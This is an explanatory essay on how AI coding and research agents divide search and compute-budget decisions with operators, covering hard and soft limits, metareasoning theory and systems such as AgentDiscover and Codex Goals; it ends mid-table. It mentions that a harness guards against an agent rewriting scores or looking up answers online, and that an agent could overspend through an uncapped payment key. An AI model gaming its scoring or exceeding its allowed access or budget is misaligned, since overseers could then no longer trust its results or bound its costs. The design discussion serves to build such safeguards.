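# How much control AI agents should have over their own search and compute budgets, and what limits could bound it

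## The decisions at issue and who can make them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The program, called the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and returns the results to the model before it produces its next output. The harness also keeps records and can enforce limits. An agent can work for hours on a single problem, and every step costs money, so someone has to decide how the agent searches for a solution and how much computation it may use. The agent itself can make some of these decisions.

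The compute discussed here is inference compute, which a trained model uses while it works on a task. Training compute is a separate, earlier expense. People measure inference compute in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), model calls, tool calls, hours or money. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent works for and that pays for this compute.

### One run and four decisions

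An agent's search trajectory is the sequence of attempts, tests, branches and restarts it goes through while working on a task. For example, an agent might be asked to make a slow program faster, using at most 2 million tokens and submitting at most 100 versions to a separate scoring program. It reads the code, rewrites an inner loop, tests the change and submits it, and the score improves. Its next two versions score worse, so it returns to the earlier one and tries a different data structure. After twenty more attempts, it abandons that approach too and starts over.

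Researchers run agents on very similar terms. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, gave a coding agent at most 100 scored submissions on each of eleven optimisation tasks. *Organon* (2026), a paper on the same kind of search, puts the problem formally. Let $f$ be the scoring program, $x_0$ the original program and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the versions that the run scores. The aim is the highest score attainable with $n \le B$, where $B$ is the permitted number of attempts, here 100. The example also has a token budget $T$ of 2 million, so let $c_i$ be the tokens that go into attempt $i$, including all the reading and testing before the submission. The run then looks for

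$$\max_{0 \le i \le n} f(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad n \le B \quad \text{and} \quad c_1 + \dots + c_n \le T.$$

Four decisions correspond to different parts of this expression: what to try next ($x_i$), how much to spend on that step ($c_i$), when to stop ($n$, which may be well below $B$), and whether the total may grow, which depends on who can change $B$ and $T$. In *Organon*, nobody can change the attempt budget during a run.

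$B$ and $T$ together make up the compute budget, and allocation is the division of that budget among the run's steps. Splitting 2 million tokens evenly over 100 attempts gives 20,000 tokens per attempt. An agent that spends 50,000 on each attempt runs out after attempt 40 and never makes the other 60, while one that spends 10,000 finishes all 100 with a million tokens left. Which does better depends on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement from further thinking minus the value of the compute it uses.

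The run needs both budgets, because the principal can infer little about cost from a cap on attempts. The agent in AgentDiscover can write its own tools and run experiments before it submits anything, and only the submission counts as an attempt. Token counts can also mislead, because a harness normally resends the conversation so far with every model call. If each attempt were a single call that added 20,000 new tokens, and nobody trimmed the history, the 100 attempts would produce 2 million new tokens and resend another 99 million. The example counts only new tokens, which is also the rule in *Task budgets*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to a budget setting for its Claude models.

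### Holding one decision without the others

In many systems for this kind of search, the model controls very little. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system, beat the existing records on about one in five of over fifty unsolved mathematics problems, according to Farahbakhsh and colleagues. It follows a selection rule that its designers wrote before the run. The rule picks some earlier programs, the model writes a new one from them, the scoring program grades it, and the cycle repeats. ShinkaEvolve adds a novelty filter to a similar loop, and MCTS-AHD arranges the programs in a tree and picks among them by a fixed formula. The model never chooses which line of work to continue, but it may still control how long it thinks about each proposal, since current reasoning models adjust their thinking to the difficulty of the problem.

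AgentDiscover lets the agent choose what to try next and gives it some control over when to stop. Its instructions call the number of submissions "a cap, not a quota", and the agent may end a session early if several different ideas have failed. This does not end the run, because the harness can open another session with a fresh context and the same database of past attempts. In one experiment, the researchers set a schedule of five rounds of ten submissions each, which the agent could not change.

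The decision of what to try next can itself be divided between an agent and a fixed rule. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), an agent chooses each operation (inspecting the code, editing it, running a diagnosis or scoring a version) and when to do it, until the budget runs out or the agent decides to stop. But Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that a fixed statistical rule still determines which earlier design guides each step.

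The decisions affect one another. An agent that controls only its spending per step can end the run sooner by using up its tokens. An agent that may stop early decides, in effect, how much of the principal's money to leave unspent. Neither power lets the agent exceed the limit of 100 attempts. The right to stop before a limit is separate from the right to go past it, and AgentDiscover grants only the right to stop.

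### The parties

Five parties can make these decisions. The model's developer acts before the run begins, through training and defaults. Training shapes how long a model tends to think and when it treats a task as finished. Defaults affect spending even when an operator makes no choice. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude Opus 5.5 works at medium effort unless the request specifies another level, while earlier Opus models default to high. An operator who relied on the old default and switches to the new model without setting an effort level therefore runs every request one level lower.

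The operator writes or configures the harness, and would normally set the figures of 100 and 2 million in the example. The user supplies the task and in some products can also adjust how much compute the agent uses. For example, Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* describes a control that makes Claude work more or less thoroughly before it answers. In a company that runs agents for its own engineers, the operator and user may be colleagues who share one bill.

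An outer controller program can make decisions during the run, using rules that people wrote beforehand. AdaEvolve, one of the systems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues survey, shifts resources between separate populations of programs and brings in new guidance when progress stalls. This adapts the search to the problem, but only within the options its designers foresaw. The agent makes any decisions that the other four leave open.

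### Four arrangements

These parties can share the decisions in many ways. The arrangements below range from giving the agent no discretion over its search to giving it full discretion over its budget.

| Arrangement | What the agent decides | Who can raise the total | A real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | The content of each new version, and sometimes how long to think about it | Operator | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, MCTS-AHD |
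| Agent free inside a cap | What to try next, how much to spend on it, whether to stop early | Operator or user | AgentDiscover |
| Agent free inside a cap and able to request more | The same, plus when to ask | Operator or user, at the agent's request | None found; Codex Goals comes nearest |
| Agent sets its own cap | All four decisions | Agent | None found; Codex has one element of it |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a Goal is an objective that it pursues over many turns without fresh instructions. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes a loop that continues until Codex judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model chooses the next action, can start a Goal and can mark it complete if the evidence supports that. Only the user or the system can pause or resume a Goal or switch it to a "budget-limited"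 state. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any blockers, and name the next useful step. This summary can work as a request for more budget, since a user who reads it may well grant more. OpenAI describes no formal procedure for the agent to request a specific amount and have it approved.

There is even less evidence about agents that set their own caps. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's reading of the Codex source code, reports that the tool the model uses to create a Goal has an optional field for a token budget, so the model can write the number itself. However, the model may use the tool only when the user has explicitly asked for a Goal, and an accounting system outside the model's control determines when the budget is used up. The model therefore has less control than an agent that decides for itself how large a budget a task should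 get.

Companies may run either of the last two arrangements privately. An operator can also accidentally create an agent with no effective cap by giving it a payment credential with no spending limit.

### Permission, ability and two kinds of limit

That accident is possible because what an agent is permitted to do and what it is able to do can differ. Suppose the operator in the example writes a limit of 2 million tokens into the agent's instructions, and also gives the agent a key to the model provider's service so that it can start helper agents. The agent is permitted to use 2 million tokens but is able to use as many as the account behind the key allows. An agent can also be permitted to use more than it is able to, if the operator raises the stated total and forgets a lower ceiling somewhere in the harness.

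AgentDiscover shows how much work it takes to prevent an agent from doing what it is not allowed to do. The scoring program never enters the agent's container. A server copies each submitted program, runs it elsewhere and returns the score, so the agent cannot alter the scoring code. The researchers also forbid the agent to look up other people's results online, and by default they remove its web tools. But the container keeps a network connection because the agent needs one to reach its model, so the researchers still depend partly on the agent following the instruction not to look up results.

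A policy bound is an explicit rule, set from outside the agent, about how much it may spend or which steps it may take. The limit is hard if the harness or infrastructure enforces it whatever the model does, and soft if the operator tells the model the limit and relies on it to comply. In AgentDiscover, once a long session costs more to continue than a new one would cost to start, the server advises the agent to finish unless it has a very promising idea. The agent can ignore this advice, but the session also has a hard time limit.

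Soft limits work only if the agent is told about them. Wang and Liu, who worked with colleagues at Google and UC Santa Barbara on a tool that reports an agent's remaining budget to it at each step, told VentureBeat that a research agent with no sense of its budget "often goes down blindly" and may use 10 or 20 tool calls on one lead before it proves a dead end. A hard limit works even if the agent isn't told about it, but it may interrupt the agent halfway through a step. Afterwards, the principal will want to know whether the task succeeded or hit a limit, and Anthropic's software for building agents ends each run with a message that indicates which happened.

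### What the caller sets and what the model sets

The caller is whoever sends the request to the model, usually the operator's harness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let the caller choose a general level of effort and leave the exact amount of thinking to the model. OpenAI has up to seven levels, from none to max, and both the available levels and the default vary by model. Within a level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Anthropic has five levels and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Lower effort also tends to produce fewer tool calls, so in the 100-attempt run the setting could change which tests the agent runs, and therefore its trajectory.

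Google and Anthropic are moving from letting callers set a thinking budget in tokens to letting them choose a general level, which leaves the exact amount to the model. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, callers can give Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of between 128 and 32,768 thinking tokens, which Google treats as a soft limit. If they set no budget, the model determines how much to use, up to 8,192 tokens. From Gemini 3 onwards, callers choose a level instead, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presents as a control on the maximum depth of thinking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 accepts a thinking budget in tokens, but the company recommends the effort setting for models that adapt their own thinking. Developers also set a minimum for some models. Callers cannot switch thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, or request an effort of none from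 GPT-6 Astra.

Callers can set a hard limit on the length of a response. OpenAI and Anthropic both count thinking towards this limit and cut the response off when it is reached. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible answer appears, in which case the caller still pays for the thinking. The limit also applies to each request separately, and an agent makes many. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, sixteen full-length responses would exceed the 2 million tokens in the example.

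Budgets for a whole task are a newer kind of setting. Anthropic's task budget, still in beta, lets the caller set a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything Claude does in response to one user message. Claude sees a running countdown and uses it to pace its work. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. The caller can send a new total midway through the task, but Anthropic documents no way for the model to raise the total itself. In an earlier edition of its guide, Anthropic warned that a clearly inadequate budget, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, could lead Claude to decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early. The current edition omits this warning. If the behaviour persists, a soft limit can change what an agent attempts before it has used any tokens.

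In Codex, the harness enforces the equivalent limit. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a token budget, then in an alpha release, that covers a whole session and stops work when it runs out. The main agent and its helpers share this budget. If each helper had its own, an agent could increase the total by starting more helpers.

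## When more thinking is worth its cost

The best point for an agent to stop may come well before its budget cap. Rational metareasoning is the theory of how to find that point. Under this theory, an agent should keep thinking only while the value of computation is positive. The statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling chess programs this way in 1968. He distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from type II rationality, which takes them into account.

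### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a formula in a series of works up to 1991. Suppose an agent has to choose an action, and can first run a computation, such as a test. The value of that computation is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b] - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief state, meaning everything it believes about its options, $c$ is the computation, and $b'$ is the agent's belief state afterward. The agent doesn't know $b'$ in advance, so the formula averages over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. $U(a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$, and the cost is in the same units. The first term is the expected utility of the best action after the computation, and the second is the expected utility of the best action now.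 If no possible result would change the agent's choice, the two terms are equal and the computation is a waste, however much the agent learns from it.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, call this quantity the myopic value of computation because it assumes that the agent will act immediately after $c$. The full value assumes that the agent can continue computing optimally after $c$, and also subtracts the cost of those later computations.

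### Two options and an unreliable test

An agent trying to speed up a program can keep its present design (option A), which is worth 0.6, or switch to a new one (option B), which is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. B has a 50% chance of working. The agent can test B with a small prototype, and the test is right 80% of the time. In this example, errors in repeated tests are independent.

Without testing, the agent should choose A, which is worth 0.6, since B is worth only 0.5 on average. One test of B comes out good half the time. A good result raises the chance that B works to 80%, so the agent switches to B. A bad result lowers the chance to 20%, so it keeps A. The expected value of its choice with the test is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$, which is 0.1 more than without it.

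After a good result, a second test will also come out good 68% of the time, which raises the chance that B works to 94%. Otherwise the chance falls back to 50% and the agent returns to A. The expected value with a second test is $0.68 \times 0.941 + 0.32 \times 0.6 = 0.832$, which is 0.032 more than the 0.8 expected from choosing B immediately.

After a bad first result, one more test on its own adds no value, because even a good result would only bring the chance that B works back to 50%, and A would still be better. But two good results in a row would raise that chance to 80%. This happens 16% of the time and makes B better than A by 0.2, so the pair of tests adds $0.16 \times 0.2 = 0.032$ before subtracting the resources they use. An agent that looks only one test ahead would value the next test at zero and stop, even if tests used almost no resources.

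These figures also depend on errors being independent. They greatly overstate how much an agent learns from a second run of the same faulty benchmark.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, give a framework for finding the best rule over any number of steps, which they call a metalevel decision process. It treats thinking itself as a sequence of moves. A state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent can run one of the permitted computations or stop, and its beliefs give the probability of each possible result. Every computation has a fixed cost $\lambda$, and on stopping the agent receives the expected worth of the best option. A policy $\pi$ specifies what to do in every state, and its value starting from state $s$ is

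$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda N + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the agent performs, $S_N$ is the state in which it stops, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected worth of option $i$ given the results by then. In the example, the only thing that matters about the results is how many more of them are good than bad.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours further computation, the best policy does too. An agent with accurate beliefs and the right price for computation can therefore trust the rule when it favours continuing, but not when it favours stopping. Callaway and colleagues add that the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. In the example, that condition fails after a bad result, because the first extra test adds nothing and the second adds 0.032.

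Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already called the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Even so, a stopping rule that relies on it can be much better than none. Their program for the board game Othello used the assumption and soundly beat a standard search program with the same evaluation function, while examining far fewer positions.

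### The price sets the stopping point

So far the tests have carried no penalty. The table shows the example's results at two penalties per test, where 0.05 means one-twentieth of the value of a complete success.

| | 0.05 per test | 0.01 per test |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | One test, then act on it | Test until good results lead by three (choose B) or bad results lead by two (choose A) |
| Average number of tests | 1 | 3.85 |
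| Expected worth after costs | 0.65 | 0.745 |
| Same, with the one-step rule | 0.65 | 0.72 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per test, the penalty for a second test exceeds its benefit, and the one-step rule does as well as the best policy. With a penalty of 0.01, an agent should test almost four times as much on average, and the one-step rule stops testing too early. Only the penalty differs between the two columns, since the task, the options and the quality of the test are the same.

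Whoever sets the price therefore sets the stopping point, even if the agent makes every decision during the run. Suppose the principal pays 0.05 per test, but the agent behaves as if the price were 0.01. Its decisions are better, with an expected value of 0.783 before costs, but the tests cost 0.192 on average, which leaves 0.591. The principal would have done better to choose A without testing. The opposite error does less damage here. An agent that assumes a price of 0.05 when tests cost 0.01 achieves 0.69 instead of 0.745. An agent can overspend simply because it has the wrong price, even if it doesn't want a looser cap.

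Hay and colleagues also proved that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the example, an agent that knew for certain whether B works would expect 0.8 rather than 0.6, so perfect information is worth 0.2. The average number of tests therefore cannot exceed 4 when the penalty is 0.05 per test, or 20 when it is 0.01.

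However, this limits only the average, and a run can go on for longer if good and bad results keep cancelling out. At a price of 0.01, about 2% of runs take more than ten tests under the best policy. A hard limit of ten would stop those runs and lower the expected worth by less than 0.002, while a hard limit of one would lower it from 0.745 to 0.69. A principal who wants certainty about the maximum bill can get it with little loss of expected worth, provided the limit is well above what the task usually needs.

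The downside of more thinking can also come from the situation. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a program that must advise whether to put a 75-year-old woman in intensive care on a ventilator after she suddenly has difficulty breathing. Delay puts her at risk of cardiac arrest if she is in respiratory failure, but if she isn't, needless ventilation could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. The doctors should treat her if the probability of failure is above some threshold, but the program may need a long time to compute that probability exactly. So it estimates how its answer is likely to change with further computing, and compares the expected gain with the harm of waiting. An operator can't reduce that harm by changing a setting, and a price per token wouldn't include it. The same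 is true of more ordinary delays, such as engineers waiting for an agent to finish.

### Which computation to run next

The same framework covers the choice of what to try next. Many search programs borrow their selection rules from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model, because a gambler loses money on every bad pull, whereas simulating a bad option normally takes no more compute than simulating a good one. Bandit rules are therefore too reluctant to examine options that look poor. They also lack a stopping rule, because their designers assumed an endless series of pulls.

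An agent also cannot always score each line of work separately and pursue the one with the highest score. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known worth. Finding out the true worth of either uncertain option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should examine the first option. If it is worth 1, the agent should examine the second. The value of examining an uncertain option therefore depends on the alternatives to it. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to pursue an unusual design needs to consider how good its current best version is.

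### Anytime and contract algorithms

The effect of a cap also depends on whether the search can give a useful answer when it is stopped early. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready, and the answer gets better the longer it runs. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, studied how an agent with such methods should weigh further refinement against acting on a partial result. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. It may plan well for that time but may have no useful answer if it is stopped sooner.

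Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a small example of the value of knowing a deadline in advance. A program can use three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any point within 10 seconds. If the program doesn't know the deadline, it can achieve an average quality of at most 0.25, for instance by running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. If it knows the deadline from the start, it can choose the best procedure that fits, which raises the average to 0.37 without any extra time.

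Russell and Subramanian convert a contract algorithm into an anytime one by running it with a budget of 1 unit, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the best finished answer. Whenever an interruption comes, the last finished run had at least a quarter of the total time so far. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the stopping time in advance. On the same machine, an agent cut off without warning after 2 million tokens could guarantee only the quality of a planned run of about 500,000 tokens.

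An operator can lower the cap on an anytime search mid-run, or keep it secret, and still receive the best result found so far. With a contract search, the operator should announce the cap at the start and not change it. Even raising the cap mid-run wastes some compute, since the agent may have chosen a quick, shallow approach that it would have avoided with the larger budget.

A long agent run usually mixes features of anytime and contract algorithms. If the harness saves every scored version of a program, the run as a whole behaves like an anytime algorithm, even if the agent planned otherwise. A single model response can behave like a contract algorithm, because a length limit may cut it off before it reaches an answer. Hard limits are therefore safer between attempts than within one. When a limit has to apply within an attempt, the agent should know about it and reserve some tokens for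 its answer.

### Choosing the program instead of the computation

Rational metareasoning asks the agent to choose the best computation each time. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best computation takes time as well, and is often harder than the original problem. They would rather apply the optimisation to the program. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on its machine, in the tasks that it will face:

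$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

$L_M$ is the set of programs $l$ that machine $M$ can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of task environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is the average utility of running $l$ in those environments.

In tournament chess, a program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but lose on time. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament conditions. Such a program is bounded-optimal. It may still make mistakes on individual moves, and it need not do any metareasoning.

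This makes the agent's discretion a design question. For a language-model agent, the program includes the model, the harness and every stopping rule. To compare a fixed schedule of attempts with letting the agent choose, a designer would give both designs the same compute on the same mix of tasks and keep the one with the better average result. The designer would not need to show that each of the agent's decisions was rational. Russell and Subramanian also treat the utility function as external to the agent and part of the designer's problem. On that view, the price of compute is for whoever commissions the agent to set, even if the agent has a copy of it.

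This approach requires the designer to know roughly what the agent will be asked to do, because the best program for one mix of tasks may be a poor one for another. Finding the best program is also very hard. Russell and Subramanian managed it for simple agents that run a fixed sequence of procedures, using an automated mail sorter as their example, but they expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult for anything more general. They therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on sufficiently complex tasks, it would perform at least as well as any other program on the original machine when given a machine faster by some constant factor. This is a reasonable target for a designer who can't find the best harness.

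### The regress problem

Deciding whether to run a test uses compute, so perhaps the agent should first decide whether that decision is worth making. *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk's 1996 survey, calls the original problem $P$ and the problem of how much effort to spend on it $F(P)$. Solving $F(P)$ also takes effort, which creates a further problem, $F(F(P))$, and the series never ends. The statistician Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to decide on would always lead to this regress.

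Conlisk's practical advice is to stop at $F(P)$, because it makes sense to ask how much effort a decision deserves, but asking how much effort to spend on that question is too convoluted to be useful. He also objects to his own advice, since an agent that can't solve $P$ perfectly probably can't solve $F(P)$ either, which is often more complicated. The agent might learn the right amount of effort from experience, but only over a long series of problems that all need about the same amount. A coding agent that fixes similar bugs every day may have such a series to learn from, but an agent working on an open research problem does not.

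In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) defends the idea of optimal thinking against the charge of inconsistency. In one of his examples, a person can take $100, or take a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. They can see the number, so in a sense they have all the information, but they don't know what it implies. They could also compute the answer, look for a faster method, or buy a book of algorithms. Lipman adds these to the list of options, then adds every way of choosing among them, and so on. He proves that the expansion eventually reaches a fixed point, where another round adds no new options, though this may take an infinite sequence of rounds and then further rounds after it. The person then chooses whichever option looks best to them.

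Lipman says that the economist, not the person, works through the sequence in order to build a complete model of the person's situation. The result therefore answers the logical objection, but it gives an agent no procedure for deciding when to stop. Conlisk also doubts that the end point of such a sequence would describe a problem any real decision maker faces.

Computer scientists have mostly tried to limit the computation used by metareasoning, the process of deciding how to reason. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how an agent should divide its resources between metareasoning and solving the problem itself. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies have used greedy or approximate solutions, because the metareasoning problem tends to be harder than the original one.

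Callaway and colleagues moved most of the work of estimating the value of further thinking to a training stage. The true value lies between the value of one more computation and the value of perfect information. After a bad first test in the example above, those bounds are 0 and 0.08. With a computation penalty of 0.01, continuing in the best way adds about 0.059 before penalties are subtracted. Their program learns from practice how to weight the bounds and the penalty. On a problem of when to stop deliberating, it scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy and on average 20% above the one-step rule. Their tasks were small, and this one allowed at most 29 computations before the decision.

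For language-model agents, the regress is less serious than it sounds as long as deciding whether to take a step uses much less time and compute than the step itself. An agent can use a few hundred tokens to consider whether to start an hour-long test, and even a rough estimate may save far more time and compute than it takes. Using that many tokens to decide whether to read a short file would be wasteful, so a habit or a fixed rule is better there.

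### Training a language model on the criterion

Training is one way to give a model such habits. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the value of computation to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They gave each chain a reward:

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z).$$

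Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, $z$ is the chain of thought and $l(z)$ is its length in tokens. The model assigns probability $\pi$ to the correct answer, with or without the chain, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. The reward is high when a chain makes the correct answer much more likely in few tokens.

The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers discarded those with a below-average reward for that question and trained the model on the rest, repeating the process for five rounds in total. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains models on chains leading to correct answers and doesn't penalize length. The tests covered school science, common sense, mathematics and logic. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average chain fell from 223 to 171 tokens and accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter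 model, length fell from 215 to 146 tokens and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%. The margins of error for accuracy overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the models did about as well with 23% to 32% fewer tokens. They also wrote shorter chains for questions they could answer without any reasoning.

The method departs from the theory in three ways that matter for setting a budget. First, the researchers set the penalty on tokens at 0.1 to put it on a similar scale to the benefits, so it doesn't reflect what anyone paid for a token or what a correct answer was worth. Second, they compared only chains for the same question, so the term for answering without a chain cancels out. Training therefore favoured the best of the four chains even if none of them was worth its tokens. Third, the reward depends on knowing the correct answer, so after training the model doesn't calculate it and relies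 on the habits it learned.

Lowering the effort setting on today's commercial models has much the same effect as making tokens more expensive. But a caller who selects medium effort hasn't told the model what a correct answer is worth or what a token costs, so the model can't compare the two. Other designs, including the Meta-Reasoning Agent, apply metareasoning to the steps an agent takes. Those steps are harder to price than tokens in a chain of thought, because one test may cost a hundred times as much as another, and on an open problem nobody has the correct answer to check the agent's estimates against.

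## Fixed search procedures and agent-directed search

In 2026, several groups compared agents that choose their own next step with search procedures written beforehand. The agents usually did better, but most of the experiments changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from letting the agent choose.

### Tree search with an upper-confidence rule

Tree search arranges the programs from a run in a tree. The original program is the root, and each new version is a child of the version it came from. The search can go wrong by polishing a good branch that has nothing more to give, or by wasting attempts on bad branches. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári published a rule for balancing these risks, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It gives each branch $i$ the value

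$$\bar{v}_i + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{v}_i$ is the average score of the attempts in that branch, $n_i$ is the number of those attempts, and $N$ is the number of attempts across all the branches that start from the same program. The second term is a bonus for branches with few attempts, which the designer scales with the constant $C$.

In each round, the search program starts at the root and follows the highest-value branch until it reaches a program with room for another child. The model writes a new version of that program, and the scoring program grades it. The search program then updates the averages and counts of every branch above the new version.

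Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program. Twenty attempts have rewritten the inner loop, with an average score of 0.70, and four have tried a new data structure, with an average of 0.55. If $C$ is 0.5, the loop has a value of 0.90 and the data structure has a value of 1.00, so the search tries the data structure again. If the next two data structure attempts both score 0.45, its value falls to 0.885 and the loop's rises to 0.902, so the search returns to the loop. If the designer had set $C$ at 0.2, the initial values would have been 0.78 for the loop and 0.73 for the data structure, and the search would have stayed with the loop.

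The rule uses only scores and counts. If the same small bug made all four data-structure attempts score badly, UCT would count each score as separate evidence against the branch, while an engineer who read the code would fix the bug and try again.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, keeps the best candidate of each kind. The designer first decides what the kinds are. For the slow program, they might be combinations of data structure and memory use, laid out as a grid. The search then repeats these steps:

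1. Pick a program from an occupied cell of the grid.
2. Have the model modify it.
3. Score the new version and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or holds a program with a lower score.

A version that uses a hash table and scores 0.5 can stay in the grid even if thirty array-based versions score above 0.6, because it competes only with other versions in its own cell. This helps when a weak design could later lead to a strong one. But the search preserves only the kinds of variety the designer thought of. If a new version changes the order of operations and the grid doesn't record that, the search discards the version unless it scores higher than the older program in its cell.

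### The model as proposer

AlphaEvolve combines MAP-Elites with an island model, in which several populations of programs develop separately. OpenEvolve is an open-source system of the same type. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of such a search into four stages: retrieving past work, proposing a candidate, evaluating it and updating the record. In AlphaEvolve-style systems, the model handles only the proposal, typically in a single response. It can't look up a failed program, run a quick test before committing to an idea, or save a note about why something went wrong.

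### Thirty fixed strategies on equal budgets

Designers of these systems have kept adding components, usually with too few test runs to show whether each one helps. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 fixed strategies using more than 3.1 million model-written candidates. The researchers took apart OpenEvolve and the search procedure of TTT-Discover, which uses a relative of UCT, and added the components back one at a time. Their baseline was a greedy search that always modifies the best program so far. They tested each strategy on all 12 pairings of three mathematical problems with four models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Within a pairing, every strategy could generate the same number of candidates.

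The researchers ran each strategy five times per pairing and compared its best result with the best of five runs drawn from a larger pool of baseline runs. The strongest strategy differed from the baseline only in modifying a random earlier program 20% of the time. It beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 pairings in 91% of resampled comparisons (p = 0.023). But with 30 strategies tested, chance could easily produce one result like that, and correcting for the number of strategies raised the p-value to 0.678. The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last, beating the baseline on most pairings in only 3% of comparisons.

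Five runs are too few to detect modest differences, so this doesn't prove the 30 strategies are equally good. Some did unusually well on one pairing and badly on another. But a designer who must choose a procedure before seeing the problem has little reason to choose an elaborate one.

Gupta and colleagues also tried choosing the strategy during the run. By the halfway point, a run's score was a good guide to its final rank in nearly every pairing. So they started 12 runs with various strategies and cut them to five after a quarter of the full length, two after half and one after three quarters. This used as much compute as five complete runs and averaged 85.75%, against 84.35% for five runs of the greedy baseline. Most of the gain came from one of the three problems, the Heilbronn triangle problem, which involves spreading points out so that no three form a very small triangle. On that problem,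 three of the four models gained between 4 and 11 points and the other lost almost 4. On the other two problems, the differences were all below 1 point.

A fixed rule decided which runs to stop, so a search can benefit from adapting during a run even if the model doesn't control how it adapts. Gupta and colleagues did not test any agent that directed its own search.

### AgentDiscover

AgentDiscover (October 2026) lets the agent decide which past work to look at as well as what to propose. A database stores every idea and scored program from the run, the lessons from earlier sessions, and the links between them, such as which program came from which. At the start of a session, the agent sees the best score so far and a target to beat. It then queries the database, picks an idea or records a new one, writes and tests a program, predicts its score and submits it. The server returns the actual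 score and the distance to the target. Before the session ends, the agent writes a lesson that also covers experiments it never submitted.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed the database so that the agent can reproduce a classical selection rule with one query. A query for the best program under each idea returns the MAP-Elites selection, and a query for attempt counts and average scores along each line of descent returns the numbers needed for UCT. The agent can use these rules, combine them or ignore them. The researchers also kept the scoring program out of the agent's reach. The agent can read the database freely but can write to it only through a few fixed tools, so it can't rewrite past scores.

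They tested the system on 24 problems. One was Anthropic's kernel builder task, where the goal is to write a program that finishes in as few processor cycles as possible on a simulated chip. The table shows the lowest cycle count at two levels of spending on the model. All five systems used Claude Opus 5 at low effort.

| System | What chooses the past work to build on | Best for $25 | Best for $118 |
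|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Fixed rule | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Fixed rule | 1,344 | 1,156 |
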